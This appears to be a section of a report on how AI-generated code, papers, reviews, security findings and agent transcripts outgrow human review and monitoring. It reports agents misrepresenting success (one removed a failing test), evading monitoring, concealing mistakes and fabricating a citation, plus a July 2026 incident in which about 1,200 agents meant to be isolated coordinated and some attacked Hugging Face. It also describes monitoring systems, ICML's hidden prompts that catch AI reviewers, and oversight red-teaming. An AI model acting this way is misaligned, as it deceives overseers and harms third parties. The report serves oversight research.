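*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages of software development for the same group of more than 100,000 developers. It combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who did not, and compared how the two changed. The non-adopter's figures came from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 an apparent non-user might have been using AI privately.

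The study covers tools that complete code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. These are the combined effects of all of them:

| Measure | Level after adopting the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Agents wrote seventeen times as much code, and the researchers counted only code on projects' main branches, so it had already entered the codebase. The smaller rise in releases therefore doesn't show that developers threw most of it away. Much of the drop comes from the difference in units, because one release can hold a thousand lines or a hundred thousand, and releases can grow in size without increasing in number.

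Lines of code rose about seven times as much as pull requests, which suggests that pull requests got much longer or that a lot of code reached the main branch without one. The table therefore doesn't show that reviewers have only 30% more to read.

Demirer and colleagues, however, averaged each developer's percentage change, which gives a person with little previous activity as much weight as a very busy one, so the 17.3 does not measure total output. In an example adapted from theirs, if one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The effects in the study were larger for less active developers, so total commits probably rose by less than 180%.

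Their explanation for the narrowing is that people limit each stage. In their model, a stage such as reviewing or releasing combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows as follows:

**Growth at the next stage** = [θ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. The other parameter, σ, shows how easily extra code can substitute for human effort. Below 1, the two are complements, which means that more code is of limited use without more review. The researchers' results fit a σ of 0.25, which turns the formula into this:

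**Growth at the next stage** = [θ ÷ A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

With an illustrative θ of 0.8, doubling the code makes the next stage's output 1.49 times as large. Ten times as much code makes it 1.71 times as large, and adding more code cannot raise it further. By comparison, the first section's example of Amdahl's law, in which 80% of the work became instant, allowed a fivefold gain.

The model assumes that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, which isn't true for teams that merge code unread. The study also did not measure review time, so it cannot show that review is what holds releases back. Deciding what to build or waiting for a scheduled date could also hold them back. The formula keeps human effort fixed, though Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would move time from writing to reviewing.

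The release figure also has weaknesses. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted a tool, which for Claude Code was about 2,800 of some 17,000. It excludes private company software, and its data end in March 2026. The amount of software in a release also varies. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), the coding agent OpenCode publishes 18 releases a week, while the widely used code editor VS Code publishes 0.8.

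Other measures of code production have grown faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that after agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages (code that developers publish for others to reuse) rose to 23% on the main Python registry and 123% on the Rust one. Spam and changes in registry rules may have contributed, according to the paper.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for finished software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users have yet to find them.

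## Text, research papers and security findings produced with AI

Outside code, few organizations log what AI produces and who checks it. Providers publish the number of tokens their systems process, which rose more than 300-fold at Google between 2024 and 2026. That number is a poor guide to how much text people have to read. Better evidence comes from conference reviewers, preprint server moderators, software maintainers and, since October 2026, mathematicians, who have to judge whatever they receive.

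### Tokens processed

Google's systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Google also reported 980 trillion in June 2025 and 1,300 trillion that October, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* pointed out that growth had slowed. Growth then rose from about 7% a month between June and October 2025 to about 14% a month between October 2025 and May 2026.

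At three quarters of a word per token, the May 2026 total would come to about 300,000 words a month for every person on Earth. People cannot be reading more than a small fraction of that. The Decoder describes the total as mainly a measure of computing effort.

Counts of tokens processed normally include a model's input as well as its answers and hidden reasoning, so a request to summarize a 200-page report adds all 200 pages to the total. Agents add far more because the model processes the record of the task again at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 1,000 tokens in each of 40 steps. The model processes about 1.2 million tokens in all, although only 50,000 of them are new. If the agent then produces a 300-word report, a person has about 400 tokens to read, or one for every 3,000 processed.

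Google's interfaces for other companies' software handle roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month, a quarter of the total. Some of that software writes text for people, and some passes its output only to other programs. At OpenAI, the median researcher who worked with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, $600 buys about 90 million words, far more than anyone could read in a day.

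There is no earlier trend to subtract from these totals, since all of the growth is growth in AI use.

### Submissions and reviewers at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. Authors submit papers months ahead, and the organizers accept roughly a quarter after peer review. Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, and almost nobody gets paid for it.

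Submissions were rising before AI could write a plausible paper. At NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, they rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That is about 18% a year. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so these two totals cannot show how much of the growth came before the release.

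The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has grown much faster. According to its fact sheet (ICLR, 2026), submissions rose by 68% between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, while the number of reviewers rose by 18%. The count for the 2027 conference, which took submissions in autumn 2026, is unofficial. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) shared a screenshot of a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou that shows 55,972 submissions, more than in all previous years combined. Unlike the 2026 figure, this count may include papers that the organizers will throw out as invalid.

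The figure for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) comes from a critical blog post, argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. Voss (2026) reports in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* that a study of the same conference covered only 24,661 submissions, perhaps because the study left out withdrawn papers.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Source |
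|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | – | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | ICLR |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | ICLR |
| ICLR 2027 | 55,972 (unofficial) | – | Hiemstra |
| AAAI 2025 | About 14,500 | About 9,300 | Worked out from Verma |
| AAAI 2026 | Nearly 29,000 | 28,000 (whole program committee) | Verma |
| ICML 2026 | Over 33,000 | – | argmin |

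If ICLR submissions had grown by 18% a year from 2025, as NeurIPS submissions had, ICLR would have received about 16,000 for 2027, some 40,000 fewer than it did. AI cannot account for the whole difference, because the field has also attracted more money and more people. Still, submissions nearly tripled in one year, which is hard to explain without tools that make papers quicker to write.

ICLR had 0.63 submissions per reviewer in 2025 and 0.90 in 2026, a rise of 42%. In its retrospective on the 2026 process, ICLR (2026) reports fewer reviewers than the 0.90 ratio implies, possibly because it counts only people who handed in a review. It lists 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each. With the same number of reviews per paper and per reviewer, the conference would need about 52,000 reviewers for 55,972 papers.

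The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received about twice as many papers for 2026 as for the previous year, but its program committee tripled, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. Conferences can expand in this way because their authors are also potential reviewers, and AAAI's 29,000 submissions had 75,000 different authors. But if AI lets the same people write three times as many papers, the number of potential reviewers stays the same.

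Organizers have therefore started to tie submitting to reviewing. For its 2025 conference, ICML required at least one author of every paper to agree to review. ICLR says it rejected, without full review, a quarter of the 2026 papers that had no author on its program committee. It rejected 779 papers that way in total, so this group made up at most about 3,100 of the 19,525 submissions. The papers in the group that went to review were accepted at about half the usual rate. Many in the group clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated material, though others were excellent. About 40% had authors who had submitted several such papers. For 2027, ICLR limited how many papers this group could submit, yet the conference still received nearly three times as many as the year before.

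### How much of the text is AI-written

Companies such as Pangram sell classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, using the same principle as the classifier that Daniotti and colleagues applied to Python code. Pangram ran its detector on all the papers and reviews that ICLR received for 2026. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the detector labeled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. It found more than 50% AI text in only 9% of the papers.

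Pangram ran a similar test on reviews from the 2022 conference, written before most people had access to chatbots, and its detector classified nearly all of them as fully human. This is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes older human writing for AI text. The test doesn't show how many AI reviews the detector misses, or how it classifies a review that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected for English.

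Even a low false-alarm rate matters if the organizers want to punish people. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, about 600 of the roughly 60,000 human-written ICLR reviews would be wrongly labeled as AI-generated. These errors would barely change the estimated share of AI-generated reviews, but they would lead to about 600 wrongful accusations.

24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ* reports an earlier estimate that reviewers at leading AI conferences wrote up to 17% of reviews with AI help in 2023 and 2024. The later figure of 21% counts only fully AI-generated reviews, so comparing it with the 17% understates the change. A closer comparison is with the share of 2026 reviews that showed any sign of AI, which was over half. The two estimates come from different methods, so they cannot give an exact rate of growth.

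A fully AI-generated review does not count as human reviewing in the load ratio. If 21% of ICLR's reviews were fully AI-generated, as Pangram estimates, people wrote about 3.1 of the average 3.9 reviews per paper. The number of listed reviewers grew by 18%, but the amount of human reviewing probably grew by less.

ICML tried a method that depends less on style. In 2026, its organizers assigned each reviewer either to a ban on AI or to a rule that allowed limited help, and they hid instructions in the paper PDFs telling any AI system to insert telltale phrases in its review. They flagged about 800 reviews by people under the ban, checked each one by hand to avoid false alarms, and rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. The method caught about 2% of authors, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. That figure is a minimum, because the method worked only on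 people who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot. The blog post about the operation predicts that people will look for the hidden text next time, and it mocks the hours spent checking the 800 reviews.

Invented references are easier to prove than AI style because anyone can look them up. The detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025 and confirmed at least 100 made-up citations in 51 of them, or about 1%, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero gives no figure for the years before chatbots, when authors also got references wrong. The company was promoting a citation checker at the time.

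### Preprint servers

arXiv is the main server for preprints (papers published before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators check that each submission is plausible research but do not referee it. According to The Insider (2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years. On that trend, the server would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so roughly four fifths of the increase since 2024 is above the trend. This estimate uses only three single months, and the older trend already includes almost two years in which authors could use ChatGPT. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, though part of that growth may come from interest in AI as a subject. The Insider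 reports that submissions to the other sections doubled, but they must have grown by somewhat less, since the total rose by only 96%.

In August and September 2026, more than a quarter of new arXiv papers acknowledged AI use, according to *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the blog Proofs and Prompts. The acknowledged use ranges from a spelling check to a machine-written proof.

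Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions per calendar month because, it says, AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. It describes the rule as temporary. Rejected papers count toward the limit, since moderators spend time on those too. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If that is right, the rule could reduce moderators' workload without affecting most researchers. Submission counts since the rule began partly reflect the limit and no longer show how many papers people would like to submit.

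More papers need not mean more errors per paper. Gehrunger and his colleagues used an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract the main theorems of mathematical papers on arXiv and search for counterexamples. The model flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 and in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. The later figure represents two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. Gehrunger thinks that many authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before they post. Another possible explanation he mentions is that AI-written arguments may contain errors that are harder for an AI model to spot.

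### Security vulnerabilities

A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and someone has to confirm and repair each one. In April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search important software for such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. *Glasswing's first month*, by the security vendor Cogent, reports that a few thousand flaws of that severity enter the public catalog of vulnerabilities each month. The two totals overlap only in part, because companies often fix flaws in their own systems without publishing them.

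Anthropic gives the most detail for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it counted the findings at several stages:

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People at security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers judged the flaw real | 1,587 |
| Checkers judged it real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
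| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The rows do not form a clean sequence, because the 530 include some findings that went to maintainers unchecked at the maintainers' request. The biggest gap is the more than 4,400 of the 6,202 findings that no human had yet checked. If these hold up at the same rate as the checked ones, about 2,800 are real flaws of high or critical severity.

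Checking a security finding takes a lot of work because a person has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Anthropic later wrote that the bottleneck in cyber defense had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Based on its own figures, there seem to be two queues, one for checking and another for patching. High- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time.

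The 75 patches make the second queue look worse than it was, because software projects conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public, and most of that time had yet to pass. Anthropic also expects that it missed some unannounced fixes. But it says part of the shortfall is real, because its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers.

Part of that earlier overload came from the many poor AI-generated bug reports maintainers had been receiving, which take time to dismiss. Mythos Preview's findings added to the load, but over 90% of them were real flaws when people checked them.

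Organizations that own their code have coped better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies that used Anthropic's commercial security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic has an interest in this contrast because it sells the tool, but having paid staff to do the work is an obvious advantage.

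Most of these flaws had been in the software for some time, so the surge is partly a backlog and could fade as fewer old flaws remain to be found. The load on conferences has no such limit, because authors can always write more papers.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

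The 722 AI-generated math manuscripts that OpenAI published contain fewer than 722 separate discoveries. They belong to 372 families, and one family can hold a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even so, the volume is large for a field in which only a few specialists may be able to judge a given result. Some academics needed nearly an hour just to go through the table of contents and the abstracts, according to *De la pure folie* (2026). Assuming one specialist spent a working week on each family, reviewing the whole set would take more than seven years. After an earlier OpenAI announcement, experts spent days on a single paper of nearly 250 pages and found that two of its most exciting results used other people's recent ideas without proper credit, according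 to Scientific American.

OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. About 42% of the main results had been translated, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 that only people can check for now. The translation can also go wrong. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two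 different proofs.

People found errors in the October release quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and that two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, bringing the total to 17, or 2.4% of the manuscripts. Gehrunger's group found a 6% rate of major errors in arXiv papers, but it searched each paper systematically, while the 17 manuscripts are only those in which someone had already noticed a fault, so comparing the two rates favors OpenAI's manuscripts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

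Poor writing adds to reading time. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Others were enthusiastic, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted dozens of results he considered remarkable.

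A model produced every manuscript in the release, so there is no doubt that AI caused this growth. The release doesn't appear in arXiv's figures because OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub. In August the company had published just ten results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it lets anyone else read it.

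## Agents working in parallel and the records they leave

At the end of a task, an agent hands over its code, paper or proof and leaves a transcript, a step-by-step log of its work. A reviewer can test whether a program runs without reading the transcript, but needs it to check whether the agent followed its instructions, because the finished program may not show what the agent did along the way.

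### What a transcript holds

A transcript starts with the instructions. The model's reasoning follows, if the company records it, then an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and then the result. This cycle repeats until the agent writes a closing message to the user. If an agent delegates part of the job, each helper usually has its own transcript.

An agent's closing message can be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research lab Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and a similar share contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent that was updating a set of tests reported them as converted, but its recorded reasoning mentions removing one because it was failing. A careful reviewer could have noticed the missing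 test in the diff, but the reason for its removal was in the transcript. Transluce makes software for analyzing transcripts, so it benefits if people think transcripts need to be read.

### 30,000 agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for AI companies to publish: how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The company also released its own figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

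If both numbers cover the same agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. At that pace, an eight-hour task takes about 360 actions. If each action adds 1,000 tokens to the record, as in the previous section's example, the transcript of that task has about 360,000 tokens, or 270,000 words, the length of three novels.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median was about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic warns that turn length is an imperfect guide to how independently an agent works. One reason is that an agent with several helpers can finish sooner, although together they may leave a longer record.

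Outside investigators who examined an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 found that most of the agents' transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Some of the agents had been running for days.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, and the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" is AL4, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". At that level, a person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the result. More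 than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic says none of it was at AL5.

The step from AL3 to AL4 resembles the move from suggested lines to whole changes in code. Someone who writes one high-level request may see only the request and the outcome, while the transcript records everything in between. Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition does not require the supervisor to understand the work. Anthropic found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

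Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to derive its figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Like the percentage of code written by AI, this figure does not measure the volume of work, and it depends on how the company divides up its research. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

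The closest thing to an outside check came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and let them interview staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This supports the claim that AI has sped up the work, but it does not confirm the 26%, which measures something else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers have little evidence to check its conclusion against. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that the details could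 help others go faster.

### How often people step in

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

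An intervention shows that somebody was paying attention, but not how closely. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest available proxy for whether staff understand the work, but note that it does not distinguish a researcher who read the code and saw a mistake from one who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

A falling rate of intervention is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that over a year its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, including on the hardest tasks, and takes this as evidence that Claude's code works. But staff would also intervene less if they were running more agents and watching each one less closely. Anthropic's success rate for Claude Code sessions, which was 76% in May 2026 for the most open-ended tasks, can't show which explanation is right, because another copy of Claude judges success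 partly by whether the user had to make corrections.

### Reading one day's transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each works for eight hours on a given day. This estimate of the reading time rests on five assumptions:

- Each agent takes 45 actions an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures.
- Each action adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and nobody reads the same text twice.
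- A token is three quarters of a word.
- A person reads 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour.
- A reader does nothing else for eight hours a day.

Each transcript then has 270,000 words and takes 18 hours to read, more than twice as long as the agent worked. The table compares reading everything with faster ways of checking.

| What people read | Hours for the day's 1,000 transcripts | Full-time readers |
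|---|---|---|
| Every word | 18,000 | 2,250 |
| Every word, if each transcript has 3 million tokens | 150,000 | 18,750 |
| Every action, for ten seconds each | 1,000 | 125 |
| Every word of one transcript in 100 | 180 | 23 |
| A 300-word summary of each transcript | 20 | 3 |

If 100 engineers ran these agents and each spent an hour a day reading transcripts, the load ratio for reading every word would be 180. This result depends most on the assumed length of a step. An agent that prints whole files adds far more than 1,000 tokens per step, while one that runs short commands may add far less. The assumed reading speed could also be too high or too low, since commands and error messages are slower to read than prose, but an experienced engineer can skip pages of routine output.

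The summaries take little human effort because the agents write them, but for the same reason they have the problem Zhang found in closing messages. Reading a random sample of transcripts avoids that problem but misses most individual cases. If 2% of the 1,000 transcripts contained a severe misrepresentation, a sample of ten would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Samples taken over many days could still give a good estimate of how common the behavior is.

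### Permission requests

A person can approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them, instead of reading the record afterwards. Coding agents often ask the user before they run a command or change a file. The user then has to judge one action at a time, while a refusal can still prevent harm.

Permission requests increase with the number of agents. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 45 actions an hour and asks permission for one in five. A developer with one agent gets nine requests an hour, and a developer with ten agents gets 90, or one every 40 seconds. At the scale of Anthropic's internal platform, people could not approve every action. Spending ten seconds on each of a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours, a month's work for some 17,000 full-time staff.

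The share of agents' permission requests that users approve is hard to interpret for the same reason as the share of pull requests with silent approval. If users approve nearly everything, the agents may be asking for sensible things, or the users may be clicking "yes" without reading. A test could distinguish these explanations by including requests that a careful user should refuse and counting how many are approved. The approval rate also excludes actions that users have already allowed the agent to take without asking.

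### Monitoring by exception

In monitoring by exception, automated checks cover everything and a person sees only the cases the checks flag. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which organizations adopt AI. In the fourth, which he calls "AI-native", agents start most of the other agents, hundreds to thousands run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues report that he placed Anthropic on the third step, where people already manage only by exception, and moving toward the fourth.

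Anthropic reports that an online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about 21,000 of a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. An offline monitor examines the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. People review about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week.

Business Today reports that the offline monitor flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would mean that the monitor examines 50 to 100 million, of which people receive about one in every one to two million. This count leaves out the fact that engineers also see some of what their own agents do.

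The implied total suggests that Anthropic's transcripts are short. The 30,000 agents worked about 5 million hours a week, so each transcript would cover only three to six minutes of work. Anthropic may count each small delegated job as a transcript, or the offline monitor may also cover agents on other platforms. Either way, these transcripts are not comparable one for one with those from the July incident, which recorded an agent's whole run. Their short length may also help explain why the monitor flags 0.1% to 0.2% of transcripts, while Zhang found severe misrepresentation alone in about 2% of sessions. The two studies also differ in which agents they covered and what they counted as a problem.

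Anthropic can choose how many cases reach human reviewers. If the number of agents doubled, it could raise the escalation threshold and still send reviewers 50 cases a week. Their workload would stay the same, but they would see half as large a share of the transcripts. A steady count of escalated cases is therefore weak evidence of how much went wrong.

The proportion of blocked actions is not enough to work out how many harmful ones got through. Suppose 10,000 of the billion decisions were harmful and the monitor stopped 95% of them, letting 500 through. If instead 20,000 were harmful and the monitor stopped half, 10,000 would get through. In both cases, the monitor could reach the published total of about 21,000 blocks by also stopping some harmless actions. To tell the two cases apart, a company needs the monitor's detection rate, which it can estimate by having an agent attempt sabotage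 and checking whether the monitor detects it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for such tests, called oversight red-teaming. Their own proposal, comprehension audits, tests whether the people responsible understand the work.

Anthropic also proposed measuring how much agent activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often the monitors flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These measures describe the monitoring process well, but a monitor could score well on all three and still miss serious cases.

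Automated review also takes computing power. In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety, including 12% of the computing used for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as safety monitoring, but The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes it as safety work in general, which would include research. Monitoring probably accounts for only part of it.

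That month, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including models that concealed mistakes and one that made up a citation, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The company also promised regular reports. Six cases don't give a rate without the number of transcripts OpenAI checked.

### Reading the record of the July 2026 incident

The July incident shows how much work a single serious exception can involve. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents it intended to keep separate. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

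OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, to examine the agents' behavior. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The size of the record depends on what is counted. The agents' shared message board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send. Reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts.

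Three people working eight hours a day for six days had 144 hours, or less than seven minutes per transcript. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, as in the table's longer case, reading them all would have taken about 195,000 hours, or nearly a century for one person working full time. Reading only the messages would have taken 525 hours at 30 seconds each, and many made little sense without their context.

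The investigators therefore assigned most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Those agents often managed large groups of other agents, and together they used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could process all the transcripts once in about ten minutes, under the same assumption about their length.

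The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to check. At 500 words a page, just reading a thousand pages would take about 33 hours, nearly a quarter of the investigators' time. The reports were often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked as much as they could, but acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

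The investigators list several errors by the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

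Another difficulty was that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did most of the investigators' reading. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They are less confident in their account of this incident than in their accounts of simpler ones, though they say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

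Preliminary answers about what the agents did came within six days. METR has said that fully investigating such an incident, including whether particular training runs caused the behavior, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

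## What counts as review and how much of it people can do

The researchers who investigated the July incident could spend six full days on it, but most programmers review their colleagues' changes in a few hours a week, between other tasks. The amount of code they can review in that time depends on what they do with each change, and programmers use "review" to mean at least four different things.

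### Four things called review

An approval is a verdict someone enters on a platform such as GitHub. A read-through means a person has read every changed line. A substantive review means a person has written a comment on the change. Understanding means a person can explain the change, including why it works the way it does and how it might fail.

A change can get one of these kinds of review without the others. A reviewer who objects to a variable name without reading the rest has given a substantive review but not a read-through. A colleague who planned the change with its author may understand it fully and approve it without commenting.

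Code review grew out of formal inspections, which left less to the reviewer's discretion. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described IBM's method. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists the method's six stages, including individual preparation before the meeting and a follow-up after it, and reports that inspections took up to 3% of a project's total effort. According to the same paper, most comments in today's lighter reviews concern style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and reviewers seldom catch deep errors in logic. This claim supports the paper's argument that AI should take over inspection from people, so it calls for some caution. Still, a written comment is weak evidence that the reviewer looked for serious defects.

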